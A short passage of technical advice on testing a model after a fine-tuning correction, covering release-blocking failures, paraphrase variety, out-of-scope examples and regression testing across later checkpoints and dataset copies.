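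The developer should decide in advance which failures will block a release. If an error survives in paraphrases, the training pairs need more variety. If a correction spreads too far, the dataset needs more examples from just outside its scope. The developer should run the same tests on every later version, because training from an old checkpoint or an old copy of the dataset could bring the mistake back.
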